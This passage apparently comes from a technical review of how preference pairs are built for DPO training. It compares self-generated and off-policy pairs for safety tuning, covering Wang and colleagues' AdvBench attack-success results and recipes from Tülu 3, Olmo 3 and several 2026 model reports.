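Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that the choice of writer matters especially for safety. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters supervised training, then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, building the pairs in several ways. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, with a 5 counting as a successful attack. A second measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models, and lower is better.

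| Winner and loser | GPT-4o's rating | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 28% | 63% |
| The dataset's original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
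| The human-preferred response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |

In the first three rows, a reward model chose the best and worst responses. The methods Wang and colleagues compared made almost no difference on five benchmarks of general ability.

Whether self-generated pairs work better than pairs from the 11-model pool depends on how safety is measured. By GPT-4o's rating, self-generated pairs did better for all six models, though for three of them by only two or three points on 100 requests. When safety was measured by counting refusal phrases, the pool did at least as well for every model. The rating is probably the better guide, because an answer can be harmless without containing a stock phrase. For one Mistral model, the attack success rate was 89% by refusal phrases and 3% by rating. By both measures, training a model to prefer an outside response over its own is a bad way to teach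 safety.

Wang and colleagues argue that such pairs let the model learn a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the winners, a simple linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly from the losers, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The model had learned to tell GPT-4o's writing from its own, which is much easier than telling safe answers from dangerous ones. Safety was best when winners and losers were moderately hard to separate. Pairs that were too alike may have contained too little information about safety.

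The formula of Curci and colleagues fits this ranking well. If one model writes both responses, only the reward model's selection makes their habits differ. In a pool, a given model can write either the winner or the loser, but when GPT-4o writes every winner, all its habits predict the label. This also explains how more writers could help in one study and hurt in the other. Adding writers is better than using a fixed pair of different models, but not better than comparing a single model's responses with each other.

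However, nobody has identified the shortcut. Matching the lengths of winners and losers lowered the success rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt brought it to 53%. Another explanation, which doesn't involve a shortcut, is that pairs of the model's own responses compare the safe and unsafe things it might actually write, while a pair with GPT-4o's response may not show which of the model's own answers is safer.

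### What published recipes use

Developers of open models have used responses from other models and from the model being trained, often together. Tülu 3, released in 2024, began with 271,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues report that strong models wrote the responses and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. Blank and colleagues add that the model being trained also wrote some of the responses. Its tendency to give in to users fell slightly during DPO, but more than doubled when they instead used Qwen3-32B's responses as the preferred ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones.

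Its successor mixes the two approaches. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 260,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. According to Blank and colleagues, 125,000 are the Qwen pairs described above. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the winner and loser from responses by 23 open models, and the last 10,000 are longer conversations. At least 48% of the pairs therefore contain no response by the model itself. Curci and colleagues report that the Olmo developers found the two main kinds of pair complementary. *Olmo 3* also reports that more DPO makes the model worse beyond a point that differs by task, so its developers tuned the number of pairs as well as the learning rate.

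*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, in which a response from Qwen3-32B is preferred to one from Qwen3-0.6B. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. At first DPO lowered its accuracy, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in an ordinary model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks, DPO improved the responses without harming reasoning. A bad result with off-policy pairs can therefore have a cause unrelated to coverage.

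*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that human-written refusals were improbable under the model after supervised training, and that training it to produce them during safety training made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Using refusals that the model had written itself avoided both problems. This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues, and a density ratio would also flag such improbable preferred responses.

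Off-policy pairs can prepare agents for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes pairs built from the decisive steps in records of completed research tasks, such as whether to search before answering. The pairs familiarize the model with its tools, much as the dataset prepared Zephyr to learn from its own responses. Some teams fit the data to each model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate preference datasets for the two sizes of one model family, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares offline DPO, online DPO and several ways of combining them.
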